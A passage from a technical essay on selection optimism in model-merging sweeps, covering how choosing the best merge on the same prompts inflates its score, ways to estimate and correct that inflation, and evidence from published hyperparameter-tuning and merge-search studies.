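| Merges compared | Average gain, independent noise | Average gain, 80% shared noise | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 21 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
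| 200 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 12.0 |

The bound came out about five times higher than the bias Zhang and Zhao measured in automated model search, so they treat it as a screen. A gain above the bound is hard to attribute to selection alone, while a smaller gain could be real but needs better evidence.

To estimate ρ, the experimenter can count how often pairs of merges disagree. Two equally good merges give different results on a share d of the prompts, where

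d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

At a 70% pass rate, two merges with 80% shared noise differ on about 17 of the 200 prompts, compared with 84 if their noise were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Independent mistakes would have given 62%. By the formula above, about 60% of their noise was shared, even though the classifiers included very different designs. Neighbouring merges have nearly the same weights, so they will usually agree more. Random sampling of answers reduces this agreement, because even two identical merges can then give different replies to the same prompt.

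### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

Adding candidates increases the inflation slowly. Going from 21 merges to 1,000 multiplies the work by nearly 50 but the expected inflation by only 1.7. The number of prompts often matters more. Halving the inflation takes four times as many prompts, so going from 200 to 800 in the running example would reduce it from 2.7 points to about 1.4. A team that cuts the prompt set from 200 to 50 so it can test more merges doubles the noise in every score and also adds more candidates that could score well by chance.

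A sweep inflates its best score less when its candidates are similar. With λ in steps of 0.05, the merges at 0.50 and 0.55 may answer nearly every prompt the same way, so they don't give the search two separate chances at a lucky score. The calculation above treats every pair of merges as equally similar, and it will usually overestimate the inflation for a fine grid.

A clear winner also reduces the inflation. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Their original paper understated the bias whenever the options differed, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected. The corrected figures are:

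| Distance between true values | Bias of the winner's estimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a distance of 1, the original paper gave a bias of only 0.22. The correction matters for sweeps because neighbouring merges often differ by less than the noise in their scores. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) applies the same pattern to a corrected confidence interval, whose adjustment is large when many candidates are close and almost zero when one is far ahead.

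Near-ties harm the reported score more than the merge, since any of the tied settings would work about as well. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that when models on a language-model leaderboard are equally good, the top scores tend to be too high and the bottom ones too low. In the same way, a paper that compares its best coefficient with its worst to show how much the choice matters exaggerates the difference.

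Separate coefficients for each layer raise the risk because they give the search many more ways to fit the selection prompts. The closest evidence comes from *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), which studied classifiers whose hyperparameters, like merge coefficients, are chosen by comparing scores. One version had a single scale for all input features, and the other had a separate scale for each. The second version can match the first by setting all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse.

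In practice, the single-scale version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one. On the heart dataset, which has 13 features and 170 training examples, separate scales improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0, where lower is better, but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. The dataset that favoured separate scales had 1,300 training examples, and they cut the error there from 3.0% to 2.2%. Extra coefficients can therefore help, as they seem to have done for AdaMerging, but the experimenter needs enough data to set them.

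Selection noise can lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated score. Cawley and Talbot show this on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. As the optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters, the error estimate it was minimising kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later adjustments were fitting noise in the sample. They conclude that low variance matters at least as much as low bias in a selection score. A slightly biased score can pick better settings than an unbiased one if its errors vary less from sample to sample.

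### Searches that react to their own scores

A grid search fixes its candidates in advance, but the candidates in an evolutionary search come to depend on the selection prompts. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues study this adaptive reuse of a holdout, which is data that an analyst keeps out of training to test the result. They give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example.

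Their experiment shows how badly adaptive reuse of a holdout can mislead an analyst. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than a typical chance correlation in both. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass this check by luck, even though it uses both sets.

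The analyst then let 500 such attributes vote on each label and tested the vote on the same holdout, where it scored over 63%. Each attribute correlated only slightly with the labels, by chance, but the vote combined all 500 correlations. The holdout couldn't reveal the error because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

According to Mania and colleagues, if the analyst fixes k candidates in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest error is of the order of √(ln k/n). If the analyst uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, it can reach the order of √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, testing 21 merges on 200 prompts gives an error of 12 points for a fixed list and 32 points in the adaptive worst case. For the 1,000 trials that Akiba and colleagues scored on 1,069 maths problems, the figures are 8 points and 97 points, and an error as large as the second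 would make the score meaningless.

The difference comes from the number of merges a search could have reached. A score on n prompts can take n + 1 values, and each value could send the search to a different next merge, so the merge tried in round k could be any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1). The logarithm of that number grows linearly with k, whereas for a fixed list of k merges the logarithm is only ln k.

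If an adaptive search has to stay on a grid of 21 settings, its winner is one of those 21 merges, whatever order it visits them in. The noise in the winner's score therefore can't exceed the largest of the 21 noise terms, and the bound of 8 points in the running example still applies.

The adaptive worst case also requires an analyst who can combine lucky results freely, like the one who put 500 attributes to a vote. Someone searching over merges can change only the coefficients, and with a single coefficient all the merges lie on one line. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity between candidates limits the error in both fixed and adaptive searches. They also found that the models from a large random hyperparameter search were highly similar.

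A search over 64 separate layer coefficients has far more merges to choose from. Even with just three possible values per coefficient, there would be 3^64 merges, or about 3 × 10^30. In the running example, the upper bound on the inflation from choosing among them is 38 points, which is more than the 30 points between a 70% pass rate and a perfect score. The bound is therefore no help here, and the experimenter has to measure the inflation.

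Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm for safely reusing a holdout. It compares each candidate's scores on the training data and the holdout, and returns the training score if the two are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and after doing this a set number of times it stops returning scores. This prevented the false 63% result. But for 21 candidates and a tolerance of 5 points, the constants in their theorem require millions of holdout prompts. They say those constants aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings, though still with 10,000 holdout examples. For a sweep on 200 prompts, collecting fresh prompts for the final comparison is far simpler.

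### Estimating the inflation from saved scores

After a grid search, the experimenter can estimate the inflation without generating any new answers. This takes a table with one row per merge and one column per prompt, where each entry records whether that merge passed that prompt. The method is to choose on half the prompts and score on the other half:

1. Split the 200 prompts at random into two halves.
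2. Find the merge with the highest score on the first half, breaking ties at random.
3. Record that merge's score on both halves, and the default merge's score on the second half.
4. Repeat with 1,000 different splits and average the results.

The winner's average drop from the first half to the second estimates how much a sweep on 100 prompts inflates its best score. The real sweep used 200 prompts, so its scores were less noisy. If the merges are equally good, dividing the drop by √2 corrects for this. If they differ, the result will usually be a little too high, because the extra prompts also make the best merge easier to identify.

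Suppose, using invented numbers for the running example, that the winners average 76.6% on the halves that chose them and 72.7% on the other halves. The drop is 3.9 points, and dividing by √2 gives about 2.8. Subtracting that from the reported gain of 5 points leaves an estimated true proxy gain of 2.2. The experimenter can also compare the winners with the default on the other halves. The default averages 71% there, so the procedure of choosing a merge on 100 prompts gains 1.7 points.

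It's worth recording which coefficient wins each split. If λ = 0.65 wins 900 of 1,000 splits, the sweep has found a fairly clear peak. If the winners are scattered between 0.3 and 0.8, the experimenter has learned little about which value in that range is best and could reasonably keep the default.

Repeating the split a thousand times removes the luck of how the prompts were divided, but not the luck of which prompts were in the set, because every split reuses the same 200. Near-duplicate prompts also make the drop look too small if they land in different halves, because the second half then partly repeats the first. Five rewordings of one request, for example, should all go in the same half.

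Splitting a saved table also doesn't work properly for an adaptive search. An evolutionary search has already used all 200 prompts to decide which merges to build, so neither half is held out. Cawley and Talbot tested a similar shortcut, tuning hyperparameters on all the data before dividing it for testing, and the error estimates were too low on all 13 datasets. To measure the inflation of an evolutionary search, the experimenter has to rerun the whole search on one half and score its winner on the other, preferably for several splits.

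Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat the estimates with some scepticism and pull each one towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. In a sweep, a natural starting point is the average score of all the merges:

adjusted score = average + [V_P/(V_P + V_u)] × (score − average)

V_P is the variance of the merges' true scores, and V_u is the variance of the noise they don't share. Suppose the 21 scores average 71% and have a variance of 4.2 squared points. If 80% of the noise is shared, V_u is 2.1, which leaves 2.1 for V_P. The formula halves the winner's lead over the average, lowering its score from 76% to 73.5%.

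If the assumed distributions are right, this shrinkage removes the bias. Ben-Haim objects that analysts may have no good way of knowing those distributions, and 21 neighbouring merges provide little information about them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested similar shrinkage on language-model systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the ones that score well. Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but with 16 selection items and a greedy rule for accepting changes, errors in the estimates for particular experimental settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

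## How large the inflation was in controlled tests

Researchers can measure selection optimism directly by choosing a winner twice from the same candidates, once with the test data and once with separate validation data. In experiments that did this, the average inflation ranged from about a tenth of a percentage point to nearly three points. Some researchers conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm, but their results apply only partly to merge sweeps, which tend to use fewer prompts and a proxy score.

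### Choosing twice from the same models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five classification benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, and MNIST-1D is a simplified version of handwritten-digit recognition. The other three are language tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each benchmark, they ran 30 searches on each of eight network architectures, and each search tried 30 random configurations of settings such as the learning rate and random seed.

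In each search, they drew a training set from the pool of examples with replacement, which left out about 37% of the pool. Half of the leftover examples became the validation set and half the test set. After training the 30 models, they picked the one with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set:

gap = test accuracy of the test-chosen model − test accuracy of the validation-chosen model

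The gap can't be negative, because the test-chosen model has the highest test accuracy of the 30. On average, the gap equals the selection optimism, which is how much choosing on the test set inflates the chosen model's test score. This is because the two sets are the same size, so choosing on either one finds equally good models on average, and the validation-chosen model's test score is accurate on average, since the test set wasn't used to choose it.

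The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The standard errors are calculated from the average accuracy on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Standard error of one score | Average gap for each architecture | Searches with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.9 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |
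| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 2.1 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% |

In at least 90% of the searches with no gap, both rules had picked the same configuration, so looking at the test set gained nothing. The rest were ties between different configurations. The share of searches with no gap fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%, when Fregonara and colleagues gave one MNIST-1D network a longer search of 100 configurations and much larger validation and test sets.

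They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images. The models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%. Choosing on the test set had inflated the reported score but hadn't led to worse models.

### A system that won by looking at the test data

Zhang and Zhao investigated a comparison that their system, ORCETRA, had appeared to win. ORCETRA is a small program that uses mostly random search to look for a good prediction model for a table of data. They had compared it with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. ORCETRA got the best score on 57.1% of the datasets.

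Two faults in the comparison favoured ORCETRA. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while the other systems chose their models on training data and used the test data once. It also checked the time limit only between candidates, so a slow candidate could run far past it. ORCETRA took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

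Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 of the datasets. This time ORCETRA chose its model on validation data, a separate process enforced the deadline, and all three systems got an equal share of the machine. ORCETRA's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each rival was too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and Zhao scored the same new searches under both rules on 104 datasets to find out how much of the fall came from choosing on the test data. ORCETRA won 37.5% of the datasets when it chose on test data and 32.7% when it chose on validation data, a difference of 4.8 points, or five datasets. They attribute most of the rest of the fall to unequal computing time, which fits with FLAML's win rate rising from 11.2% to 28.0%. This part of the explanation is less exact because the rerun also changed other things, including how much data each candidate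 trained on.

Choosing on the test data raised measured accuracy by an average of 0.27 points across 79 classification datasets, against an upper bound of 1.30 points. It made no difference on two thirds of the datasets and added 3.25 points on one. Even 0.27 points matters when methods are close. In the original comparison, ORCETRA's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10 points.

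A standard significance test on ORCETRA's wins and losses against FLAML across hundreds of datasets gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. This result was misleading because both faults biased the comparison in ORCETRA's favour, and adding datasets lowered the p-value without correcting that bias.

### Evidence from replicated test sets

Each of these experiments measured the effect of a single search, but researchers reuse popular test sets for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the accumulated effect by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the larger image benchmark ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

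The order of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against severe overfitting. Each extra point on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If newer models had gained mainly by adapting to the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked annotators whether each image matched its label, and tried to choose new images with the same rate of agreement as the original ImageNet set. Average accuracy on these images was about 12 points below the original level, but it was about 2 points above that level when they instead picked the images with the highest agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed because so few annotators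 saw each image. Some images got into the new set because their measured agreement was too high by chance, much as a merge can score highest in a sweep by luck. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out the possibility that reusing the test set inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would have left the ranking unchanged. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, ran a cleaner test. They reconstructed 50,000 handwritten digits from the original MNIST test set that its creators had never distributed, so nobody could have tuned a model on them. A standard network misclassified 1.08% of the reconstructed digits, compared with 0.82% of the 10,000 distributed ones. Settings that did best on the distributed digits also did best, or nearly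 best, on the reconstructed ones.

Yadav and Bottou explain this by pairing. When two classifiers answer the same questions, the comparison depends only on the questions where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the first classifier alone is right on a questions and the second alone is right on b. For a single comparison fixed in advance, the first is better with about 95% confidence if

a − b ≥ 1.7√(a + b)

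Four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to tell two classifiers apart, whereas comparing the error bars on their individual scores would require a difference roughly ten times larger. This is why a reused test set can still rank models correctly after its absolute scores have become unreliable.

Merges scored on the same prompts get this benefit too. In the running example of 21 merges and 200 prompts, suppose the winner and the default differ on 18 prompts, with the winner ahead on 14 and the default on 4. The winner's lead of 10 is more than the 7.2 the formula requires. But the sweep compared 20 alternatives with the default, and correcting for that many comparisons, as Yadav and Bottou suggest, raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2.8. The winner would then need a lead of 12, so the 5-point gain could still be luck.

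### How a merge sweep compares

Test-set size explains much of the difference between benchmarks. Averaged over architectures, the gaps Fregonara and colleagues measured were between about half and one standard error on all five benchmarks. Zhang and Zhao's 0.27 points was also about half a standard error for their typical test set of 6,000 rows. At the running example's standard error of 3.2 points, the same pattern would make the winner's score 1.7 to 3.1 points too high, which fits the 2.7 points calculated earlier for merges that share 80% of their noise. So an effect that is negligible on a test set of 11,000 photographs could account for half of the reported 5-point gain.

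Shared mistakes among the candidates also limited the inflation, as they usually do in a merge sweep. Candidates in an adaptive search can be just as similar. Mania and colleagues sampled 20 networks from an automated architecture search and found that, on average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images.

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) report the measurement closest to a small merge sweep. They compared eight configurations of one language model, which differed in the randomness of its answers, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. On each of four benchmarks, they repeatedly drew 64 questions, gave them all to every configuration, and picked the winner. The winner's score was too high by 1.6 to 3.5 points on average.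 When they instead gave each configuration its own draw of eight questions, keeping the total at 64, the winner's score was too high by 7 to 21 points. One configuration could now draw easier questions than another, and each score depended on eight questions instead of 64.

A sweep on 200 prompts has more questions than this but also more candidates. If the candidates are about equally good, adjusting the shared-question figures for both differences gives an inflation of roughly 1 to 3 points. This rough estimate may be too high, because neighbouring merges probably agree with each other more often than a model with step-by-step reasoning agrees with the same model without it.

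Test and validation data lead to the same choice more often when the candidates differ clearly in quality. Fregonara and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10 learning rate by a factor of 100 and found no gap in many searches, which they attributed to one configuration usually standing out. A fine grid of merges may not contain a candidate that stands out.

The biggest difference is that a sweep scored with a keyword rule can have a gap between the proxy and the target. Fregonara and colleagues both chose and judged models by accuracy, as Zhang and Zhao did for their classification datasets, so those experiments had no such gap. Repeating the paired experiment with the keyword rule wouldn't reveal the gap, because the rule would make the same mistakes on both sets of prompts.

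### Is tuning on the test set harmless?

Fregonara and colleagues base their defence mainly on rankings. On three benchmarks, the eight architectures ranked in the same order whichever data was used to choose the configurations. On each of the other two, two adjacent architectures swapped places, but the difference between them was far smaller than the variation from run to run. The top architecture did not change on any benchmark.

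They add that the practice is already common. The organisers of the GLUE language benchmark withhold its test labels, so the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa both tuned and reported scores on the development data. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to disclose when they do this. That is good advice even if the inflation is large, because a reader who knows the number of candidates and test examples can estimate how much to discount the score.

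The ranking argument requires every method to get the same kind of tuning. ORCETRA gained wins because it alone used the test data for selection. Even equal tuning doesn't guarantee equal inflation. On RTE, the average gap was 1.26 points for one architecture and 2.81 for another. Those architectures scored almost 15 points apart, so the difference didn't affect their order, but a 1.5-point difference in inflation could reverse the order of two merging methods that are only a point apart.

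The argument does not support a claimed gain over an untuned model. Selection does not inflate the default merge's score, so the measured gain includes all of the winner's inflation. A similar comparison had misled Zhang and Zhao in an earlier test on 1,635 datasets, where ORCETRA's search beat the best of its standard models on 87.8% of the datasets, with a median improvement of 3.6%. The search's score was the best of a median of 48 test scores, while the standard models' score was the best of at most twelve. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in prompt tuning, where accounting for selection could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default.

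Fregonara and colleagues also call the inflation small because it was less than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. That comparison makes sense for a single run, but averaging many runs reduces the random variation without reducing the inflation. For the best MRPC model, the inflation was 0.99 points and the standard deviation was 1.33. Over 30 runs, the standard error of the average falls to 0.24 points, about a quarter of the inflation.

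Tuning can also produce a worse model than the default, even when the choice is made on separate validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. Among runs that had at some point found a real improvement of at least 0.1 points over the default or the first configuration tried, about 60% ended with the best of the configurations that had led on validation score. In about 10%, later configurations with better validation scores had displaced the improvement, and the final choice was worse than the starting point. In two of the studies, this happened in more than 15% of runs. Small datasets and a single validation split made the problem worse, so sweeps on a few hundred prompts are a concern.

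Fregonara and colleagues list several limits of their study. They measured one search at a time, so their figures leave out the effect of many teams reusing the same test set. They covered only image and text classification, and most searches tried only 30 configurations. They used only random search, and warn that methods which learn from earlier scores might produce larger gaps. Schneider and colleagues found mixed evidence on this when they compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely to end on a configuration worse than one that had led earlier, but the loss was smaller when it did. Neither study tested an evolutionary search over merge coefficients.

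## Keeping selection prompts apart from reporting prompts

Scoring the chosen merge on fresh prompts takes little extra computing. In the running example, the sweep needed 4,200 answers (21 merges on 200 prompts each), while scoring only the winner and the default on 400 fresh prompts needed 800. It's harder to make sure the fresh prompts had no influence on the choice, and to decide how much they should differ from the selection prompts.

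### The procedure

1. Remove near-duplicates from the whole pool of prompts, including translations and light rewordings.
2. Group the remaining prompts by source or template, and assign whole groups at random to selection or reporting.
3. Write down the coefficient grid, the score and the rule for choosing a winner.
4. Run the sweep on the selection prompts.
5. Freeze one merge.
6. Score that merge and the default once on the reporting prompts, and publish both scores.

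Grouping matters because safety prompt sets often contain many variants of the same prompt. Suppose a pool of 600 prompts consists of 60 jailbreak templates, each filled in with ten harmful requests. If the experimenter splits the prompts one by one, nearly every template ends up in both sets. If a merge happens to refuse one template's odd wording, that luck then inflates both its selection score and its reporting score. Assigning all ten prompts from a template to the same set prevents this.

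Prompts that share a template also give less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. If c is the correlation between a merge's results on two prompts from the same template, then n prompts, with m per template, are about as informative as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) unrelated prompts. With c = 0.3 and ten prompts per template, 200 selection prompts are about as informative as 54 unrelated ones.

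The selection rule should cover ties and side conditions. For example, an experimenter might keep the merge with the highest keyword score among those that answer at least 90% of benign prompts, and break ties in favour of the coefficient nearest 0.5. Freezing the merge means fixing everything that affects its score, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the phrase list in the keyword rule. Anyone who adds a phrase to the list after reading the replies to the reporting prompts is using those prompts for selection.

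In the running example, the experimenter freezes the winner and scores it and the default on 400 fresh prompts. The keyword rule passes 292 of the winner's replies (73%) and 284 of the default's (71%). The winner's lead has shrunk from 5 points to 2 because its score fell from 76% while the default's stayed the same. The remaining lead of eight prompts could still be partly due to chance, and the gap between the proxy and the target remains. If there are too few prompts for two sets, the experimenter can repeat the split many times and average the results.

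### Prompts of the same kind and of a new kind

Reporting prompts produced by the same process as the selection prompts, such as a random split of one pool, remove selection optimism but test nothing else. Prompts from another source, language or style of attack also test transfer, meaning whether the gain carries over to conditions the sweep never covered. The number of groups in the pool affects whether a split produces similar or new prompts. Randomly splitting 60 templates gives two similar sets, but holding back one of only three sources effectively gives reporting prompts of a new kind.

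Testing the winner on both fresh prompts of the same kind and prompts of a different kind lets an experimenter distinguish luck in selection from poor transfer. Suppose the winner leads the default by 5 points on the selection prompts, 2 on fresh prompts of the same kind, and zero on jailbreaks in another language. About 3 points of the original lead were luck, and the other 2 failed to transfer. With only the foreign-language prompts, the experimenter would see the whole gain disappear without knowing why. The comparison has to use leads over the default because one set of prompts may be harder than another.

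Akiba and colleagues used separate problems of the same kind for selection and reporting in their evolutionary search, which merged a Japanese language model with two maths models. They reported results on a published set of 250 school maths problems in Japanese, translated from the first 250 test problems of the English benchmark GSM8K. For the search, they translated the other 1,069 test problems. They had first tried GSM8K's training problems, but the maths models had already been trained on those, so the scores weren't accurate. The chosen merge solved 52.0% of the 250 reporting problems, compared with 35.2% for the better of two default merges of the same models. Selection optimism can't explain this 17-point gain, because the search never used those 250 problems.

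They also ran a suite of nine Japanese tasks, most of them unrelated to maths. The merge averaged 70.5, against 66.1 for the Japanese model it came from. Without the suite's own maths task, the average gain drops from 4.4 points to about 2.5. On one of the other eight tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 72.1 to 65.7. The merge therefore improved much more in maths than elsewhere, as you would expect from a search scored on maths.

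Smaller selection sets save computing but are easier to overfit. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) cut the computing for this kind of search about fiftyfold by scoring candidates on a small random subset of problems, about 2% of the data in the Japanese case, and using a statistical model to estimate the results on the rest. To check that the search wasn't just exploiting the small subset, they ran it on an Italian model merged with itself and found no improvement. This control is useful but weak, because versions of a single model differ less than merges of two models, so the search had fewer chances to find a candidate that scored well by luck. Their method also has the source models answer the full dataset before the search begins, so anyone using it should remove the reporting prompts from that dataset first.

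### What counts as contact with the reporting prompts

The reporting prompts stop being fresh once anything about them affects the choice of merge. Using their scores to narrow the grid, choose between merging methods or decide when to stop searching has the same effect as using them to pick a coefficient.

A merging method can also use the reporting prompts without seeing their labels. AdaMerging tunes its coefficients on unlabelled test data, as He, Zeng and colleagues note in *MergeBench* (2025), a comparison of merging methods. This fits the merge to those inputs, so the resulting score may be a fair estimate for someone who has all the inputs in advance and can tune on them, but not for a model that has to answer new requests.

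Choosing among finished results is also a form of selection. Akiba and colleagues also built merges that stack layers from different models. The order of the models affected performance, so they tried every combination and reported the best scores. They don't make clear whether they compared test scores. If they did, selection biased the reported scores somewhat upward, even though each search used separate problems.

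Experimenters are most tempted to reuse the reporting prompts after a poor result. Suppose the frozen merge scores 70% on the reporting prompts and the default scores 71%. The experimenter widens the grid, finds a new winner on the selection prompts and scores it on the same 400 reporting prompts. If the two winners are equally good and share 80% of their noise, publishing the better result inflates the reported score by about 0.6 points on average. Publishing the best of ten inflates it by about 1.6 points, which is most of the 2-point gain in the running example. One extra look therefore does limited damage, provided the experimenter discloses it. It is cleaner to move the used prompts into the selection set and collect new ones for reporting.

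Some repeats are acceptable. Jeong and colleagues discarded and reran measurements from one machine because its network connection was unstable, not because of the scores. They had fixed the protocol for part of their tests of SLIM in advance, and they list where they departed from it. For example, they dropped a planned comparison after seeing results that made it seem unnecessary. Such a list lets readers judge which decisions the results could have influenced.

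### How much of a search's gain carried over

The controlled tests by Fregonara and colleagues left out evolutionary search. Jeong and colleagues help fill that gap. For each of two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they merged eight experts: two in following instructions, two in maths, two in coding, one in translation and one in safety. Every search used the average score on five benchmarks, and five others played no part in selection.

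| Ability | Selection benchmark (items) | Held-out benchmark (items) |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | IFEval (541) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (805) |
| Maths | GSM8K (1,319) | MATH-500 (500) |
| Coding | MBPP (500) | HumanEval (164) |
| Translation | FLORES+ dev (800) | FLORES+ devtest (8,096) |
| Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench (320) | WildGuardTest (749) |

The two translation sets are of the same kind, while the other held-out benchmarks test the same broad ability in a new way. The next table gives average scores out of 100. The evolutionary search scores are means of three runs and, at each stage, are for the merge with the best selection score so far.

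| Method (merges scored) | Gemma, selection | Gemma, held-out | Llama, selection | Llama, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (0) | 50.1 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 33.2 |
| MetaGPT (0) | 62.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 35.5 |
| Grid, one shared coefficient (21) | 52.0 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| SLIM (36) | 66.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Evolutionary search (10) | 51.5 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 38.3 |
| Evolutionary search (50) | 63.5 | 45.5 | 60.0 | 43.3 |
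| Evolutionary search (100) | 65.3 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| Evolutionary search (150) | 66.4 | 48.7 | 63.9 | 47.2 |
| Evolutionary search (200) | 67.4 | 49.0 | 64.6 | 45.5 |

Much of evolutionary search's gain on the selection benchmarks carried over to the held-out benchmarks. On Gemma, the selection average rose by 15.9 points between the first 10 merges and the full 200, and the held-out average rose by 16.3. Points on the two sets aren't exactly equivalent, but a search that mostly fit noise would not produce this pattern. On Llama, the selection average rose by 10.6 points and the held-out average by 7.2.

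The end of the Llama search looks more like overfitting. From 150 to 200 merges, the selection average rose from 63.9 to 64.6 while the held-out average fell from 47.2 to 45.5. The standard deviation of the held-out scores across the three runs was 1.5 points at 150 merges and 1.9 at 200, so the fall could easily be chance. The last 50 merges took about 5.6 GPU-hours, with no visible improvement in the held-out scores.

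On Gemma, after 200 merges, evolutionary search led MetaGPT, a default that uses no scores, by 5.0 points on the selection benchmarks but trailed it by 1.6 points on the held-out ones. A paper that reported only the selection benchmarks would have presented the search as a clear improvement. On Llama, the search was a clear improvement, leading MetaGPT by 10 points on the held-out benchmarks.

The 21-point grid is the closest match to the running example. On Gemma, it beat equal weights by 1.9 points on the selection benchmarks but lost by 0.5 on the held-out ones. On Llama, it beat them by 6.9 points on the selection benchmarks and 4.4 on the held-out ones. A gain of about two points on the selection benchmarks was therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, while most of the large gain carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

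### When the selection winner was the wrong choice

Jeong and colleagues compared SLIM with a simpler method that skips the fitted quadratic and keeps the best of the 36 single experts and equal-weight pairs SLIM scores. On Llama, the simpler method chose an equal mixture of the official instruction-tuned model and the safety expert, while SLIM chose the same two experts in a 70/30 ratio. When the team scored both merges on the same machine, the equal mixture scored 1.0 point higher than SLIM's merge on the selection benchmarks, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 4.1 points lower on the held-out benchmarks (95% interval 2.5 to 5.6).

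Most of the held-out loss came from instruction following. IFEval checks whether replies obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and the two merges scored about the same on it, 36.4 and 37.9. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a merge's whole answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length. The equal mixture scored 10.0 on AlpacaEval, and the 70/30 mixture scored 34.8. New IFEval prompts probably wouldn't have revealed this difference, because IFEval doesn't measure the quality that changed. The unmerged instruction-tuned model also beat the equal mixture on the held-out average, 46.5 to 43.2.

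On Gemma, by contrast, SLIM's merge scored 1.1 points higher than the best pair on selection but 1.6 points lower on the held-out benchmarks. A more flexible version of SLIM, which fits a cubic to 120 merges, scored slightly higher than the original on selection for both models but 1 to 2 points lower on the held-out average. Differences of about a point in selection score were a poor predictor of which merge would do better elsewhere.

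They were also a poor guide to which experts belong in the merge. Jeong and colleagues resampled the benchmark items 1,000 times and chose the experts again each time. On Gemma, the best pair was the two instruction experts, with an average of 65.34, but a pair that included the safety expert scored 65.19 and won in 41% of the resamples. Whether the merge contained any safety training beyond what the instruction experts already had could therefore depend on which test items happened to be in the benchmarks. SLIM kept the same three experts in every resample, in nearly the same proportions, because it could mix both pairs instead of picking one. On Llama, the best pair changed in only 8% of resamples, while SLIM added a third expert in 26%, usually with a small weight.

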